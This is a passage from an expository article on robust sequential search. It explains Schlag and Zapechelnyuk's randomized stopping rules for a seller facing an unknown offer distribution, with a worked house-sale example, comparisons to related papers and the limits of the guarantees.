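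In an August 2020 draft, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk point out that the guarantee also limits the value of knowing the distribution. If an owner can secure two thirds of the optimum, learning the true distribution could raise her expected payoff by at most half.

### Why the guarantee can fall to a quarter

Now suppose any number of different values can beat the outside option, with no upper limit on their size. An owner who is offered €1 million can't simply take it, because a later offer may make it negligible by comparison. She is in much the same position as before the offer, which suggests using the same *q* whatever offer she holds.

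The worst case is again a rare and enormous offer. She gets a fraction 1 − κ of the best possible chance of finding it, as before. But she doesn't take it straight away, because something even larger might follow. She continues to stop with probability *q* each round, and gets only a fraction κ of the offer's value on average. Her share of the optimum is therefore

κ(1 − κ),

which is highest at κ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Her probability of stopping is again (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), but she now applies it to every offer.

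Stopping more readily at high values can weaken the guarantee. Suppose κ is 1/2 when she holds the dealer's bid and 1 when she holds €10 million. If she holds the dealer's bid and a rare offer of €10 million is worth waiting for, she gets half of the optimum. But once she holds €10 million, she stops for certain, so she gets almost none of the optimum if a far larger offer is worth waiting for.

The guarantee has to hold there too. If she holds *y*, her fraction against a much larger *z* is (1 − κ(*y*))κ(*z*). To keep this product above 1/4, she would have to keep raising κ as her best offer grew. But κ can't exceed 1, so for high enough values κ(*y*) and κ(*z*) can be almost equal, which makes the product at most about 1/4. So no rule based only on the best option so far can guarantee more than 1/4 of the best possible payoff.

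### Why a modest outside option restores the higher guarantee

An upper limit helps because she no longer has to hesitate over very good offers. Once her best offer *y* is at least a fraction η of *x̄*, stopping secures at least that fraction of anything she could have had. For lower offers, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk let her stop as readily as she can without letting her guarantee fall below η in case *x̄* is still to come. Her probability of stopping is

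(1 − δ)(1 − η)/((1 − δ)(1 − η) + (√η − √(*y*/*x̄*))²),

where η is calculated from her original outside option and doesn't change.

The remaining case is a best available value somewhere between the outside option and *x̄*. Such a value can lower the guarantee only if she loses a lot by missing it and also waits a long time before taking it. She loses little by missing values near the outside option, and she takes values near *x̄* almost at once. If the outside option is at least about 1/89 of *x̄*, no value in between is bad enough in both respects. The worst distributions then contain only zero and *x̄*, as in the developer example, and the guarantee is again η.

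Schlag and Zapechelnyuk proved that this threshold lies between 1/90 and 7/100, and calculated it numerically as 0.0112. At the threshold, the guarantee is 54%. With an outside option of one thousandth of *x̄*, the same stopping formula guarantees about 41%, and the worst case occurs when the best available value is about 3.5% of *x̄*. As the outside option shrinks further, the guarantee falls towards a quarter. Nobody has a simple formula for the best rule below the threshold, but the August 2020 draft describes how to construct one step by step, starting from the highest values.

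Knowing an upper limit on payoffs helps a searcher who also has an outside option, because the two together limit how much she can lose by stopping too soon. That knowledge was no use to a searcher who measured herself against the hindsight maximum.

### The rule in a house sale

Suppose the dealer bids €100,000, no buyer could pay more than €600,000, and the discount factor is 0.95. The outside option is one sixth of the maximum, so the rule guarantees two thirds of the best possible payoff. A rule that doesn't randomize can guarantee a fraction of at most 100,000/(0.95 × 600,000), or about 0.18.

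| Best offer so far | Chance of stopping each round | Share of that offer she gets on average if nothing better comes |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 9.1% | 67% |
| €150,000 | 14.3% | 77% |
| €200,000 | 22.6% | 85% |
| €300,000 | 58.2% | 97% |
| €360,000 | 90.5% | 99% |
| €400,000 or more | 100% | 100% |

If no buyer ever beats the dealer, the owner gets about €66,700 on average instead of €100,000. Among markets where she should wait, her rule does worst when a buyer offers €600,000 with probability 1/19 each round and nobody else beats the dealer. Waiting is then worth €300,000, and her rule earns €200,000. In both cases she gets exactly two thirds of the best possible average payoff.

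She does better in other markets. If the best buyers offer €300,000 and come often enough to be worth waiting for, she gets at least 78% of the optimum. If offers are spread evenly between zero and €600,000, she gets about €352,000 on average by following the rule, which is 81% of the €434,000 she would get if she knew the distribution.

The formula is awkward, but a rough version works nearly as well. The August 2020 draft tests rules whose probability of stopping rises linearly with the best offer. With a discount factor of 0.95, an owner could stop with a probability of 4.8% plus 0.39 percentage points for each 1% of *x̄* in her best offer. For any outside option of at least 1/89 of *x̄*, her guarantee is at most 6.6 percentage points below the best possible one.

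### Why past offers make no difference

The owner's probability of stopping depends on her best offer and not on the others. Suppose she has had thirty offers, the highest being €150,000. She has good reason to doubt that anyone will pay €600,000, yet she stops with the same probability as if €150,000 had been her first offer.

When the owner's outside option is above the threshold, remembering offers other than the best one can't raise her guarantee. In the developer example, no rule guarantees more than η, even if it uses the whole history. With more possible values, the owner faces all the distributions from that example and many others, so η is still an upper limit. A rule that looks only at the best offer already reaches it.

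The proof for the developer example starts with any rule whose probability of stopping changes over successive empty rounds. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk replace it with a rule that stops with a constant probability, chosen to give the same payoff at the start if no developer ever calls. They show that, whatever the chance of a call, the constant rule's payoff lies between the original rule's lowest and highest payoffs across rounds. In its worst round, the original rule therefore does no better than the constant one, and that round determines the original rule's guarantee.

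Past offers can still help an owner in most ordinary markets. If she took thirty low offers as a sign of a poor market, she would avoid a lot of waiting if she was right, but she would lose part of her guarantee in the unlikely case that a much better buyer was still on the way. An owner who is confident she can rule out such cases has a good reason not to use this rule.

### Re-optimising after a good offer

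An owner who receives an offer of €200,000 may want to start again, treating it as her new outside option. Because it is a third of the €600,000 maximum, she can now guarantee herself 75% of the best possible payoff, according to the formula for η, instead of two thirds. To do so, she has to lower her probability of stopping from 22.6% to 13.0%, which better protects her against missing €600,000.

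But her original guarantee depended on her sticking to the original rule. If €200,000 is the best offer in the market, then once she has received it, the original rule gets her 85% of it on average and the new rule only 75%. Planning to switch therefore worsens her prospects in that market from the start. The final version of *Robust Sequential Search* doesn't allow switching and lists good rules for re-optimising as an open question.

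The August 2020 draft contains a partial answer. If her outside option is at least one sixth of *x̄*, re-optimising after every improvement does not lower her initial guarantee. If the best offer in the market is €200,000 and comes often enough to be worth waiting for, re-optimising lowers her worst fraction at the start from 79% to 71%, which is still above two thirds. Markets with offers of €600,000 determine her guarantee, and she takes such an offer immediately under either rule.

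| Best offer so far | Chance of stopping if she re-optimises | Guarantee from here, original rule | Guarantee from here, re-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 9.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| €150,000 | 10.9% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| €200,000 | 13.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| €300,000 | 18.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| €400,000 | 27.6% | 70.2% | 88.4% |

For this owner, re-optimising seems clearly better. It has the same guarantee at the start and a higher one after every good offer. When offers are spread evenly up to €600,000, it earns about €366,000 instead of €352,000. With a smaller outside option, there is a trade-off. If that option is worth one twentieth of the maximum, for example, re-optimising lowers the initial guarantee from 58.6% to about 55.8%. If offers have no upper limit, re-optimising makes no difference, because the rule is the same whatever she holds.

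Schlag and Zapechelnyuk refer to a follow-up, *Robust Search: How to Learn from the Past Without Priors?* (Karl Schlag and Anton Sobolev, 2020 working paper), which investigates re-optimising. It studies searches with a limited number of rounds in a more specific setting and also requires the guarantee to hold after every new piece of information.

### Is a quarter worth having?

The rule guarantees only a quarter of the optimal payoff, and it can be wasteful in ordinary markets. With a discount factor of 0.95, the owner refuses every offer with 95% probability, however good it is. If offers are spread evenly up to €600,000, she earns about €231,000, or 53% of the optimum. The rule suits only someone who has no idea how high offers might go, or whose outside option is almost worthless compared with the offers that might arrive.

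The figure is low partly because the guarantee has to hold after every history. In their 2025 conference paper *Data-Driven Sequential Search*, Brown and Uru studied searchers who decide in advance how many options to look at. They proved that such a plan can secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected payoff of a searcher who knows the distribution.

A short argument gives the same figure in the discounted model. Suppose *n* = δ/(1 − δ) is a whole number, such as 19 when δ is 0.95. The searcher looks at *n* options and then takes the best thing she has. Let *c* be the reservation value of the true distribution, and let σ now be the probability that an option beats it. By the equation for the reservation value, an option that beats *c* does so by *c*/(*n*σ) on average. The chance that at least one of the *n* options beats *c* is at least *n*σ/(1 + *n*σ). Multiplying this chance by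 the average value of such an option gives

(*n*σ/(1 + *n*σ)) × (*c* + *c*/(*n*σ)) = *c*.

So the best of *n* options is worth at least *c* on average, before discounting. Waiting *n* rounds multiplies this by δⁿ, which is 37.7% for δ = 0.95 and never below 1/e. If her outside option is worth more than *c*, she gets at least the same fraction of its value.

This plan involves no lottery, although without an upper limit no deterministic rule has a performance ratio above zero. The two results are consistent because the plan's guarantee applies only at the start. After 19 worthless options, the searcher takes her outside option even if waiting could be worth a thousand times as much. Whether the lower guarantee is worth accepting depends on whether she will have to justify her decisions during the search. Someone who is searching for herself and trusts herself to keep to a plan has little reason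 to accept a guarantee of a quarter instead of 37%.

Knowing something about the shape of the distribution helps more. Brown and Uru show that a fixed number of looks guarantees about 53% of the best possible payoff for distributions with a monotone hazard rate, a class with fairly thin tails that includes the normal distribution. The guarantee rises to 73% for exponential distributions with an unknown average and 83% for uniform distributions with an unknown maximum. In the uniform case, no rule can guarantee more, even one that responds to the values seen. *Essays in Sequential Search* (Uru, 2026) describes the approach as choosing the right amount of search effort rather than a cutoff.

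A more basic objection is that a fraction of the optimum may be the wrong thing to care about. In *Robustness in Search and Experimentation*, Malladi (2026) asks why a firm should care about what it could have achieved, and which formula is right for comparing that with what it did achieve. One possible answer is to assume that the searcher herself cares about the comparison, and is less satisfied with a given payoff when more was possible. This assumption fits a chief executive whose board will make the comparison anyway better than it fits an owner who just needs money for her next house, since 67% of a low optimum may leave the owner worse off than 30% of a high one.

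### Stopping by lottery

Few directors would be satisfied to hear that a search had ended at random. Random stopping also occurs when searchers minimize regret rather than guarantee a fraction of the best possible payoff, as the shoppers do in Sobolev and Parakhonyak's *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Search Without Priors*.

The guarantee holds before each toss but not after it. Suppose the owner has only the dealer's bid of €100,000, waiting is worth €300,000, and the toss comes up "stop". She gets one third of the optimum, although her rule guaranteed two thirds before the toss. A director could object that the decision lost more than a third of the optimum, but could not object to the rule on that ground. Drawing a random stopping date in advance gives the same odds and has the same problem, because once she knows the date has come, she is in the same position as after the toss.

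The lottery is easier to defend when someone runs many similar searches. A company selling 110 such houses separately could take the dealer's bid on ten of them in the first round and keep the other hundred on the market. Its average payoff would then be close to the expected payoff in the guarantee, provided the searches don't all depend on the same piece of luck.

### Where the guarantees stop applying

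The guarantees assume that offers are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution, which still allows offers to share an unknown component. In the August 2020 draft's example, job offers depend partly on the state of the market and partly on the employer. Each state of the market gives a different distribution, and the guarantee holds under each one. But the state has to stay the same throughout the search, or the searcher could lose more than the guarantee allows.

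Schlag and Zapechelnyuk also assume full recall. In the developer example, only the dealer's bid has to remain available, since the owner takes any better offer at once. With more possible values, she often holds a good offer for several rounds before accepting it, and she would lose it without recall. They leave open what she could guarantee without recall.

The guarantee assumes that waiting reduces the payoff by a percentage rather than a fixed sum. With a fixed cost per round, a long search can leave the searcher with a negative payoff, and promising a fraction of the optimum makes little sense. The August 2020 draft shows that the rule guaranteeing a quarter of the optimum still works with both kinds of cost if the outside option is worth at least twice the present value of paying the fixed cost forever. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a fixed cost of €1,000 per round, that present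 value is €19,000, so the outside option must be worth at least €38,000. Without discounting, the condition can never hold. The final version omits this extension and lists search with additive costs as a topic for future work.

A quarter may not be the best possible guarantee when values have no upper limit. The August 2020 draft said no rule could guarantee more, but the final version proves this only for rules based solely on the best option so far. It leaves open whether a rule that also uses the rest of the history could do better. No such rule can guarantee more than one half, because that is the limit even when only one value beats the outside option.
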